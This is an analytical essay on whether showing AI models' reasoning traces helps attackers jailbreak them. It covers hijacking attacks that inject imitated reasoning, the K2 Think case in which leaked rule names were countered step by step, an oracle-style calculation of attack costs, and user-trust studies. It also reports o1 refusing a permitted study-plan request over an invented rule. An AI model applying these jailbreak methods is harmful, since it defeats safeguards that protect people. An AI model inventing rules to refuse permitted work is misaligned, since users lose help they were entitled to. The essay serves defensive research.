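# Does showing an AI model's reasoning help people jailbreak it?

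## How reasoning is displayed and what an attacker can see

Companies train the AI models they offer to the public to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Since late 2024, several companies have sold models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services let users read it. If the model refuses a request, the reasoning may show why, and an attacker could use that to reword the request. Companies have drawn different conclusions from this risk about how much reasoning to show.

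### Between the question and the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not hold up. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates the trace the same way it generates the answer, and uses the trace to write the answer. The trace can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

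Some of that text may be safety reasoning, in which the model considers whether a request breaks its rules. Some models are trained to do this. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini (2025) defines deliberative alignment as training that teaches a model to reason explicitly through safety specifications before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the developer gives a model the relevant rules and collects the traces and answers it writes. The developer then deletes the rules from the record and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns both the content of the rules and the habit of consulting them. After that, the developer uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from a scoring model that has access to the rules. Other groups train a weaker model on traces from a stronger one, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies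 this version.

A model trained with deliberative alignment can write the relevant safety rule in its reasoning trace because it has learned the text of the rules. Older methods used the written rules only to label training examples, so the model never learned their text. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) goes further and fixes the format. Each refusal in the training data starts with a statement of what the user wants, followed by a verdict on whether and why the request falls into one of eight harm categories, such as harassment, self-harm or privacy violations, and then the refusal. An attacker who reads the full response sees how the model interpreted the request, which category it chose and why.

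OpenAI published a similar sample trace from its o1 model, in which the user had disguised a request with a simple cipher. The model decodes the message, quotes the phrase that made it suspicious, notes that the cipher is probably meant to get around the policy, and goes through the policy. The visible answer is a one-line apology. OpenAI chose the sample to showcase the method, so it doesn't indicate how often traces are this explicit, but it does show how much more a trace can reveal than the answer.

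### Raw trace, summary or nothing

A user of a reasoning model may see the raw trace, which is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. The user may instead see a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or filtered version usually written by a second model, or only the answer after a wait.

Summaries vary considerably in how much of the reasoning they reveal. The example in OpenAI's documentation, for a question about the capital of France, has a short heading and a few first-person sentences, mostly about keeping the reply brief. Anthropic goes further, saying its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking. When the model refuses a request, the key idea may well be its reason for refusing.

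Which form of the reasoning a user gets depends on the service, not on the model's parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an older version of its documentation, records that most customers of the Claude 4 models received summaries, while customers with a special need for the full output from the same models could ask the sales team. Services can also differ in how they return the reasoning of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it. OpenAI released two such models with their full chain of thought, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). When a developer at Mozilla.ai tried one of them on several hosts for *Standardized Reasoning Content*, each host returned the reasoning in its own way. A company that builds an application on such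 a host also chooses what its own users see.

A service can hide a model's reasoning trace only from people who use the model through that service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read everything it writes, including the trace.

### The attack as a loop

*Jailbroken* (2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt to get an on-topic response to a request that the model should refuse. Finding a modification that works can take many tries, with the attacker revising the prompt after seeing each result. The feedback channel is whatever the attacker observes after a failed attempt and can use in the next one.

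Software can run this loop without a person in it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe a method called PAIR, in which one language model writes the attempts, queries the target model (the model under attack) and refines its wording from the results. It often needs fewer than 20 queries. Its targets included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and none of those is a reasoning model. The loop therefore works on ordinary replies alone, and a trace can only be an addition to a feedback channel that was already good enough in many cases. (Some attacks hardly use the loop. Peng and colleagues also cover methods that compute a hostile string of characters from an open model's parameters and then carry it over to other models. A displayed trace would make little difference to those.)

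Here is what an attacker may be able to observe, from the least informative to the most:

1. Whether the model refused. This is at most one bit of information per attempt, and a program can usually pick it up. To detect refusals automatically, *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) uses a list of about twenty stock phrases, roughly half of them apologies or variants of "I cannot".
2. The wording of the refusal. Several other phrases on that same list already hint at a ground, since "not ethical" and "not accurate" are different complaints. A longer refusal may name the rule outright.
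3. A partial answer. The model gives general information and holds back the specifics, so the attacker can see roughly where the line runs.
4. A reasoning summary, which may name the concern without the details.
5. A raw trace, which may contain the suspicious phrase, the rule, the arguments on either side and whatever the model worked out before it decided to stop.

This order is approximate. A three-sentence explanation of a refusal can be more useful to an attacker than a vague summary of the model's reasoning, and a trace that hardly discusses the rules may be less useful than either. APIs also provide small signals. Anthropic's can attach a category label to a refusal when a request tries to extract the model's reasoning. OpenAI's can mark a response as interrupted by a separate content filter, so the attacker knows that the model itself did not decide to stop.

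How much more an attacker learns from seeing the reasoning depends a lot on how much the refusals explain. OpenAI (2024), in its safety report on o1, noted that outside testers found some of the model's refusals terser than those of the older GPT-4o, with less explanatory context. The same report describes an extreme case, in which a user asked for a study plan to apply to a Chinese university. In the trace, o1 concluded that writing one would amount to academic cheating, but the user received only a one-sentence refusal. The user could not have worked out the reason from that sentence or from OpenAI's policies, which contained no such rule. An automated monitor found 91 cases of invented rules among 102,443 traces (0.09%), so such refusals are rare, but only the trace reveals their cause.

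### Diagnosis, imitation and leakage

A displayed trace could help an attacker in three different ways, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

One use of the trace is diagnosis. The attacker reads which concern led to the refusal and changes the part of the request that raised it. This works only to the extent that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer. OpenAI calls faithfulness an open research question in the o1 report, and in some cases the trace plainly contradicts the answer. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) prints an example from a model after a round of fine-tuning, in which the trace concludes that the correct response is to proceed with the story the user asked for, but the answer is a refusal. An attacker who believed that trace would learn nothing about what to change. This single excerpt cannot show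 how common the mismatch is.

An attacker can also use a trace to imitate how the model writes when it reasons. Text in that style, placed in the request, may pass for reasoning the model has already done. The hijacking attacks of 2025 worked roughly this way. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the best known of them as injecting thoughts from the stage after the safety check, so that the check never takes place. The attacker needs examples of the model's style, which could come from traces of harmless questions, but doesn't need to know why the model refused any particular request.

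The trace can also leak harmful content directly. A model may work out a harmful answer before deciding to refuse, and the trace then contains that answer. In a model card passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI advises developers who use its open-weight models not to show users raw traces without filtering or summarising them. One purpose of summaries is to prevent such leaks. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reports that when OpenAI announced more detailed summaries for o3-mini in February 2025, it explained that an extra step removes unsafe content from the raw trace and then simplifies what is left.

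OpenAI ran its standard set of refusal tests on o1-preview and found that in 0.06% of completions, the reasoning summary contained disallowed content and the answer did not. The tests were OpenAI's own and the easier of its two refusal sets, so a determined attacker might get more leaks. The leakage rate also doesn't show whether summaries help an attacker work out why a prompt was refused. A summary that named the exact phrase behind a refusal would have passed this check, because the reason for a refusal is not disallowed content.

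Whether showing a model's reasoning helps people jailbreak it is mainly a question about diagnosis. Imitation and leakage also matter because experimenters who give attackers a full trace make all three possible, and a higher success rate does not by itself show which one caused the increase.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a puzzle magazine runs a chatbot on a reasoning model. The magazine's instructions let the model help with words and old puzzles but forbid solving clues from a competition that is still open. A reader asks for a seven-letter word for something that carries a railway over a valley, and mentions it is for this week's prize crossword. The model refuses.

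If the chatbot shows no reasoning and refuses with a one-line apology, the reader has to guess why. It might refuse all crosswords, give hints but not answers, avoid anything with a prize, or object only to the current issue. If exactly one of *n* such guesses is right and the reader tries them in random order, one per message, finding it takes (*n* + 1)/2 messages on average, or 2.5 for four guesses. A fuller refusal, such as "I can't help with competitions that are still open", reduces this to one message even when no reasoning is shown. A partial answer ("think of something with arches") shows that crosswords aren't forbidden and also gives away some of the solution.

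Suppose the service shows this summary: "The user wants a crossword answer, and the model is checking the magazine's rules on competitions." The reader learns that the competition is the problem, but not that a closed competition would be fine.

In the raw trace, the model writes that "viaduct" fits, that "this week's" means the competition is still open, that a clue from last month would be allowed, and that it should therefore refuse. This allows diagnosis, because the reader can see that "this week's" is the phrase to remove. It is also leakage, because the reader now has the solution and doesn't need to send another request. The trace also gives the reader an example of how this model reasons about the rules, which they could imitate. If the magazine adds a filter that deletes solutions from displayed traces, it will remove "viaduct" but leave the remark about "this week's".

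The arithmetic overstates how much the trace helps, though. A reader could ask what a bridge that carries a railway over a valley is called, which drops the crossword, the prize and the date at once and works without knowing which of them triggered the refusal. Knowing the exact trigger saves attempts only when changing everything at once is difficult. That happens when the suspicious parts of a request are also the parts the attacker needs, so that a thorough disguise would produce a useless answer. The attacker then has to look for the smallest change that gets through, and a trace could shorten that search considerably.

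## The case for hiding reasoning from users

The main argument for hiding a model's reasoning is that, after a refusal, an attacker can use the displayed trace to work out what to change before trying again. Most defences against jailbreaks make attempts fail more often rather than preventing them entirely, so an attacker needs more time and more accounts, and the company has more chances to notice. Even with harmful content filtered out, a trace that shows why the model refused weakens these defences, because the attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt.

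### Who has made the argument

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known hijacking attack of 2025. The team, based at Duke University, advises companies to stop displaying safety reasoning, including both the passage where the model judges whether to allow a request and any later mention of policy while it works on the answer. They argue that such passages hint at how a request fits the rules, and that attackers can learn from them how to steer the model. They welcomed a change OpenAI had made to the web version of o3-mini, which displayed "None" in place of the reasoning for certain dangerous requests.

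Kuo and colleagues' advice goes somewhat beyond their experiment. Their attack relied mainly on imitated reasoning, and it also worked, with material borrowed from o1, against a version of o3-mini that displayed no reasoning. They acknowledge this and ask for a second defence against imitated reasoning. They state the argument about diagnosis without testing it separately.

Anthropic made a similar point in February 2025, even though it had decided to show users the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* notes that visible thinking gives a user more information per query, which may reduce the resources needed to find ways around the safeguards. It adds only that, "Anecdotally", seeing the reasoning "may" help users understand how to jailbreak the model. The card cites two earlier papers for the first point and nothing for the second. Anthropic's announcement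 for general readers, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), is just as tentative. So Anthropic thought the risk plausible, but not serious enough at the time to outweigh the benefits of showing the reasoning.

Later work repeated the claim before there was much evidence for it. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) repeats that exposed traces can leak policy to attackers, and describes the earlier findings on reasoning and security as anecdotal. Its experiment compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. One of the attacks tested, an automated method that builds a jailbreak over several steps, succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others. It succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against its non-reasoning counterpart.

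The experiment can't show that the visible trace caused this result, because the models in each pair differed in their training and the researchers never compared the same model with its trace shown and hidden. The result also comes from only one of 35 probes, and it was reversed in the Llama family (26% for the reasoning model, 48% for the other). Across all the attacks, the reasoning models were slightly harder to break.

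Leading providers now conceal their models' reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit information leakage, according to a research abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. Protecting intellectual property has nothing to do with jailbreaks, so we can't tell from this trend how much weight the companies give to limiting leakage.

### The precedent in cryptography

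In computer security, an oracle attack is one where the attacker sends a system many inputs and uses its reactions, such as error messages, to work out a secret. The system never reveals the secret directly, but each reaction narrows down what the secret could be.

The classic case concerns encrypted internet traffic. Many protocols used to encrypt messages in blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes. A message rarely fills its last block, so the sender fills the gap with padding bytes, each set to the number of bytes added. One byte of padding has the value 1, and two bytes both have the value 2. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and usually sends back an error if it is wrong. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that this error is enough for an attacker to decrypt messages.

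The scheme he attacked, cipher block chaining, recovers each block of the message like this:

*P* = *D*(*C*) ⊕ *B*

Here *C* is the encrypted block, *D* is decryption with the secret key, *B* is the previous encrypted block, and *P* is the readable text. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who has intercepted *B* and *C* can change *B* and send the pair to the receiver without knowing the key.

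1. The attacker replaces the last byte of *B* with a guess, *g*, and watches for a padding error.
2. For one of the 256 possible guesses, the last byte of the decrypted block comes out as 1. That is valid padding, so the error doesn't appear. (Occasionally the padding is valid for another reason, for example because the block happens to end in 2, 2. One more query settles which it was.)
3. The last byte of *D*(*C*) must then be *g* ⊕ 1. Combining this with the original last byte of *B* gives the last byte of the message.
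4. The attacker now sets the last byte so that it will come out as 2, and searches for the second-last byte in the same way. The rest of the block follows, byte by byte.

This takes at most 256 guesses for each of the block's 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total, and the attacker never learns the key. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2¹²⁸ possibilities, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros.

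The error in this attack reveals only one bit of information, the same as a bare refusal from a chatbot, but it is so useful because it is about a single byte. The attacker can solve each byte separately, so the numbers of guesses add up instead of multiplying. Being able to check one piece on its own therefore matters more than how much the system reveals in total. A reasoning trace that names one concern at a time could let an attacker work out a jailbreak piece by piece in the same way, which I think is the best part of the comparison.

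The first fix was to make all failures look alike. Identical error messages weren't enough, because a receiver that stopped as soon as it found bad padding answered slightly sooner. From February 2003, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ran the remaining check even when the padding was bad, so that all failures took nearly the same time. In 2013 researchers exploited the small timing differences that remained, and in 2016 others found that OpenSSL's fix for that attack had introduced a new vulnerability. Newer protocols instead use encryption that rejects any altered message before the receiver looks at the padding.

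For reasoning models, this history supports hiding the reason for a failure as a first measure. It also suggests that some information usually still leaks, and that the lasting solution is a model that resists jailbreaks even when the attacker knows its rules. No such model exists yet, so slowing attackers down still has some value.

The comparison has limits. A padding check is always accurate, and the secret stays the same between attempts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get a different reason the next time, or no refusal. An attacker also never has to work out the same byte twice, but knowing why a model refused may not be enough to avoid another refusal.

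### A toy calculation

Suppose a model could have eight concerns about a request, and three apply. An attempt succeeds only if it answers exactly those three. The attacker knows that three apply but not which ones.

If a refusal reveals only that the attempt failed, the attacker has to try different combinations of concerns to answer. There are 8 × 7 × 6 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 ways to choose three concerns out of eight, and trying them in random order takes (56 + 1)/2 = 28.5 attempts on average. If each refusal also reveals one concern that the attempt left unanswered, an attacker who starts by answering none succeeds on the fourth attempt, because the first three refusals reveal all three concerns.

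Other kinds of refusal fall in between or do even better:

| What each refusal reveals | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Only that the attempt failed | 28.5 |
| How many concerns are still unanswered | 6.75 |
| One concern that is still unanswered | 4 |
| Every concern that is still unanswered | 2 |

The attack in the second row works much like the padding attack. The attacker adds one concern at a time, keeps it if the count goes down and otherwise drops it, and succeeds on finding the third real concern, which takes 3 × 9/4 = 6.75 attempts on average. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from seeing the count, which doesn't require the model to name any concerns. If ordinary refusals became noticeably softer as an attempt got closer to succeeding, an attacker could get much of the same benefit without seeing a reasoning trace.

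The gap between blind search and search guided by refusals grows quickly with the number of possible concerns. If five of sixteen possible concerns apply, there are 4,368 combinations, and blind search takes 2,184.5 attempts on average. If each refusal names a new one of the five, the sixth attempt succeeds.

These numbers depend on three assumptions about the model, and each can fail.

The concerns have to be separate, so that answering one doesn't raise another, but in real requests they often aren't. For example, a crossword reader who explains at length why the competition date doesn't matter draws attention to the date.

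The trace also has to be faithful to help an attacker. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that, based on its results so far, models very often base decisions on factors they don't discuss in their thinking. A model may also describe rules that don't exist. A public vulnerability note on jailbreaks (Cullen, 2025) includes a reply from the Chinese company DeepSeek to a report that its model had revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. The company said it regarded the case as an ordinary jailbreak and that the model had hallucinated the instructions. If DeepSeek is right, the attacker jailbroke the model without learning anything real about its rules.

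Finally, the attacker has to be able to remove a concern named in the trace by rewording the request. Suppose rewording has an independent one-half chance of removing each concern. An attacker who knows all three concerns then succeeds on only one request in eight (½ × ½ × ½). The trace doesn't help with a concern that no wording can remove.

The figure of 28.5 assumes that the attacker must answer exactly the three real concerns. If answering at least those three were enough, the attacker could answer all eight at once, just as the crossword reader could drop every suspicious detail. The figure also assumes that the attacker guesses blindly. Real attackers read the wording of refusals and have some idea of what models object to, and the automated method PAIR works without seeing a reasoning trace.

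### K2 Think, September 2025

The closest thing to a real demonstration of the oracle argument involves K2 Think, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI and G42 (2025), a university and a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, launched it on 9 September 2025. Users could click on an answer to read the whole trace. According to Çıtak (2025), in *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*, Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, broke through the model's safeguards within hours. Adversa's own account is dated 11 September.

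Adversa AI's *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability* describes three attempts to get a model to give instructions for starting a car without its key. The model refused the first, which the company's testing software generated, but its reasoning trace included the name of a set of strict refusal rules. The second attempt repeated the first with a few words added to counter those rules. The model refused again, but the new trace contained a reference to a further layer, its primary guiding principles. The third attempt countered both layers, and the model complied. Adversa reports that the approach also worked for a request about malicious software.

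Here the traces revealed the names used for the rules in the model's instructions, and the attacker used those names. Adversa first noticed this as a partial leak of the system prompt. Unlike in the crossword case, the traces didn't reveal which part of the request was the problem, and the attacker never removed anything suspicious from it.

That matters because K2 Think was already bad at keeping its instructions secret. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the developers' technical report, included safety test results published on the day of the launch. The model scored 0.35, where 1 is perfect, for resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. An attacker might have obtained the same names by asking for them, even if the model's reasoning had been hidden.

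The model was also fairly easy to jailbreak in general. Cheng and colleagues report scores of 0.77 for resisting attacks that try to redirect the model, 0.43 for resisting a well-known family of role-play attacks and 0.47 for refusing to assist with cyberattacks, with 100 test cases for each. If the first score is a rough guide, each attempt has a 23% chance of success, and at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 54% of the time (1 − 0.77³) without any feedback. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. But a success on the third try isn't surprising enough to prove that the trace was responsible.

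Adversa ran no control, such as giving other testers the same number of attempts with the trace hidden, or adding words that countered rules the trace had not mentioned. The sequence still suggests that the trace helped, because the model complied just after the attacker countered the second layer the trace had revealed. But this was one vendor's demonstration on one model, with two requests and no success rate.

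The write-up's numbers are also inconsistent. In its summary, the model goes from invulnerable to fully compromised in five or six tries, but the worked example takes three. In another passage, each failed attempt reveals a further 20% of the defences until the fifth succeeds. The write-up gives no data for that pattern, so it is best read as an illustration.

According to SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*, Adversa doesn't claim that the attack will necessarily work on other systems. Polyakov told the magazine that most mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, don't show users their full reasoning or spell out their safety logic. This is doubtful for DeepSeek, which Kuo and colleagues had described in February as sharing its full chain of thought. Adversa is less careful in its own summary, where it warns that systems from major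 technology companies "could be vulnerable right now".

Neither MBZUAI nor G42 appears to have replied publicly to Adversa or announced a fix. The technical report had already listed better resistance to such attacks as an active priority. The developers' next release, K2 Think V2, was more open than the first. MBZUAI (2026) announced it in January 2026 as open from end to end, including its training data. Because the original model is open-weight, attackers could have run it themselves and read the trace even if the website had hidden it.

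### Whether explainability and security conflict

Polyakov generalized from the case, telling SecurityWeek that the attack is "proof that explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible". He said an AI system can be either transparent and hackable, or opaque, secure and untrustworthy, and he compared reading a trace to bargaining with someone whose mind you can read. Adversa AI also warns that in hospitals, banks and schools, visible reasoning might help people commit insurance fraud, manipulate trading systems or cheat.

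One jailbreak of one weakly defended model can't prove such a general claim. Adversa's first recommendation also counts against that claim, because it advises companies to remove mentions of specific rules from the displayed reasoning, which makes sense only if the rest can stay. The oracle argument supports hiding safety reasoning, but it gives no reason to hide how a model solved an equation, which a user can check without seeing the model's refusal rules. Separating the two is difficult in practice because a model may mention a rule anywhere in its trace.

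Adversa proposes several other defences, and the toy calculation roughly indicates which would help. One is to pick at random which of the triggered rules the model mentions. This makes no difference in the toy example, because every unanswered concern is equally useful to the attacker, and the fourth attempt still succeeds. Fake rules would help more, because an attacker who answers a concern that doesn't apply spoils the attempt, but they would also deceive every honest user who reads the trace.

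Making users wait longer after each refusal looks more promising, especially when combined with hidden reasoning. Suppose a service makes users wait one minute after the first refusal and doubles the wait each time. An attacker who sees the reasoning and succeeds on the fourth attempt has waited 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 minutes. One who can't see it and succeeds on the 28th has waited 2²⁷ − 1 minutes, or about 255 years. Attackers can avoid the waits by using a new account for each attempt, but this takes about 28 accounts without the reasoning and four with it.

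## The case for showing reasoning to users

A company that hides its model's reasoning to slow down attackers hides it from all users, most of whom aren't trying to jailbreak the model. One argument for showing the reasoning is that people want to read it. A stronger argument is that reading it helps them tell good answers from bad ones. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested the second claim, with mixed results.

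### What honest users lose

Suppose a reader asks a puzzle magazine's chatbot about an old clue, "Flower of London (6)", and gets the answer "orchid". The reasoning trace shows that the model took "flower" to mean a plant. In cryptic crosswords the word often means something that flows, so the reader can point this out and get "Thames" in the next reply. The reader might not notice from the answer alone that the model had misread the clue.

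Attackers make the same diagnosis after a refusal, so it's hard to help honest users without also helping attackers. But the two groups mostly need different traces, because honest users usually want the reasoning behind an answer and attackers want the reasoning behind a refusal. The main exception is an honest user whom the model refuses by mistake, like the o1 user who asked for a study plan.

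Anthropic gave three reasons for showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw thinking in February 2025. The first was trust. It wrote that users who can observe the thinking can understand and check answers more easily, and might get better ones. The second was research, because Anthropic staff had looked for deception by comparing what a model thinks with what it tells the user. The third was that the thinking is often fascinating to read.

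The same announcement listed drawbacks besides jailbreaking. The raw thinking sounds more detached than Claude's normal replies because Anthropic didn't apply Claude's character training to it. It also contains wrong and half-formed ideas. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show the thinking of later models.

OpenAI has made part of the same argument while keeping its raw traces hidden. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said users had told it that seeing how the model reasons supports better-informed decisions and builds trust. Some users replied that they still wanted the full trace. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of doctors' views on AI-assisted diagnosis, concludes that doctors are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in high-risk cases without a transparent justification.

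Developers also have a practical need to see a model's reasoning, because it helps them debug the products they build on it. In 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers had used the raw reasoning to find errors in the model's logic and adjust their instructions. One said they now had to guess why the model failed. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another user wrote that the raw reasoning had explicitly identified flaws in the material they supplied, which the final answer did not address.

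Complaints on a forum don't show how many developers were affected, but Google, which made the change, largely agreed with them. In one reply in *Massive Regression*, it accepted that the summaries lacked the depth people needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote in the same thread that the value of raw thoughts was clear, and that they could become a critical requirement as models do more within their reasoning. He also said that very few people who use the ordinary Gemini app read the thoughts. So the demand for raw traces may come from a small group that needs them badly.

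The programmer Simon Willison objected to hidden reasoning on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) pointed out that customers pay for the hidden tokens as output but never see them. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for prompts that benefit from reasoning. If a model used that whole allowance and then wrote a 500-token answer, the customer would see about 2% of the output they paid for. Willison's main complaint, however, was that for someone who develops with language models, running a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model evaluated it "feels like a big step backwards".

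Researchers outside the companies also benefit, because they can study a readable trace without asking the model's maker. Anthropic read the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a competitor's model, in an experiment on honesty in reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines why models miscount, using stored traces from a hosting provider that included the reasoning for 117 of 122 measurements. If every commercial service hid its traces, researchers could still do much of this work on open-weight models, but they would know less about the closed models that many people use.

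### More trust and better-placed trust

A person can trust a model more without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. An experiment can distinguish these effects by measuring both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If displayed reasoning raises both rates by the same amount, it has only made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

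Showing reasoning can raise users' trust without helping them judge the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Some saw five seconds of "thinking" before each reply, in which the chatbot stated that it aimed to be supportive or to rely on expertise. The advice came from the same prompt in every version, so users could not judge its quality from the thinking. Participants still saw the chatbot with the expert thinking as trustworthy and competent, and described the one without thinking as less warm.

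Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran the largest experiment comparing answers with and without reasoning, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions. One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw a short or a long version of the model's reasoning.

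In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model both knew each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also got a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience, and Chen and colleagues told them that the model didn't have it. Participants who saw no reasoning followed the model in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw the long one. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one.

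This looks like misplaced trust, since people followed the model more when they had good reason to overrule it. The effect is modest, about one extra decision in 25. Part of the smaller gain may also be harmless, because reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the model was sensible, and so left less room for improvement in the second.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) come closer to the choice companies face by comparing an answer alone with a raw trace and with a summary. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each group had 25 people, and two of the groups saw arguments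 written after the answer instead of a trace.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the paper's table, people who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones, so their trust was better placed. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. For the raw trace, these results don't support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct.

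The study is too small to settle the matter, though. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the gap's 14.8-point improvement between the first two rows would have a margin of error of 19 points. The true effect could be large or zero, and the rate of accepting wrong answers could have moved several points in either direction without the study detecting it.

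People were also poor judges of when a trace had helped them. When they called the raw trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Users who ask for more reasoning because they find it useful may therefore be responding to how convincing it is.

The two experiments may differ because readers could find the problem in the model's reasoning in one but not the other. When DeepSeek-R1 gets an exam problem wrong, its reasoning may contain the mistake. In the hiring task, the model lacked a fact it needed, and its reasoning about the other facts could look sensible. If so, showing reasoning would help people catch the model's mistakes but not notice what information it was missing.

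*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a much bigger benefit. Its 50 participants, recruited through in-class announcements, reviewed solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats, some with a planted mistake. They found the faulty step in 95.5% of cases when the solution was plain step-by-step text and 60.0% when it was a direct answer. They also raised fewer false alarms about correct solutions with the step-by-step text (7.7% against 12.5%).

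That comparison favors the step-by-step format, because a direct answer has few steps in which to plant or find a mistake. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is poorly suited to direct answers. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages for each format rest on at most 50 judgments, split between flawed and correct solutions. Participants also read tidy explanations written on request, which are easier to follow than a raw trace. More structure didn't reliably help. Participants most liked a format that begins with a plan, but they found the mistake in only 57.1% of cases with it.

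Other studies lack a group that saw only the answer. They can't show whether displaying reasoning helps, but they do show how much people miss when they read it:

- Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check solutions to school maths problems. Plain text led to 73.5% error detection, and an interactive diagram of the same steps to 85.6%.
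- Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral situation. Readers flagged a contradiction 69.0% of the time but a missing step only 39.4% of the time, and they flagged 15.5% of the sound arguments too. The more they agreed with the verdict, the more they trusted the system and the fewer errors they found.

Real traces are longer and messier than most of this material. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model went back and corrected itself. Kambhampati, one of the three researchers behind the exam study, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem, and that most users can't understand it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies of AI agents, which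 carry out tasks for people. In those studies, a display meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Google DeepMind found a similar problem among its human fact-checkers. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), evidence gathered by an AI helped these raters a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and stated confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced their overall accuracy. Readers can use links to evidence to check an AI's claims against the world, but they can mostly check a reasoning trace only for internal consistency.

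Showing a model's reasoning seems to make people agree with it more often. It seems to help them tell right answers from wrong ones only when the mistake is visible in the reasoning and they can recognise it. None of these studies involved refusals, so a company could hide only the reasoning that ends in a refusal without losing the benefits the studies measured.

### When the trace leaves out the real reason

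Even a careful reader can be misled if the trace doesn't show what determined the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue more generally that the reasoning models write out can be misleading, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of the models.

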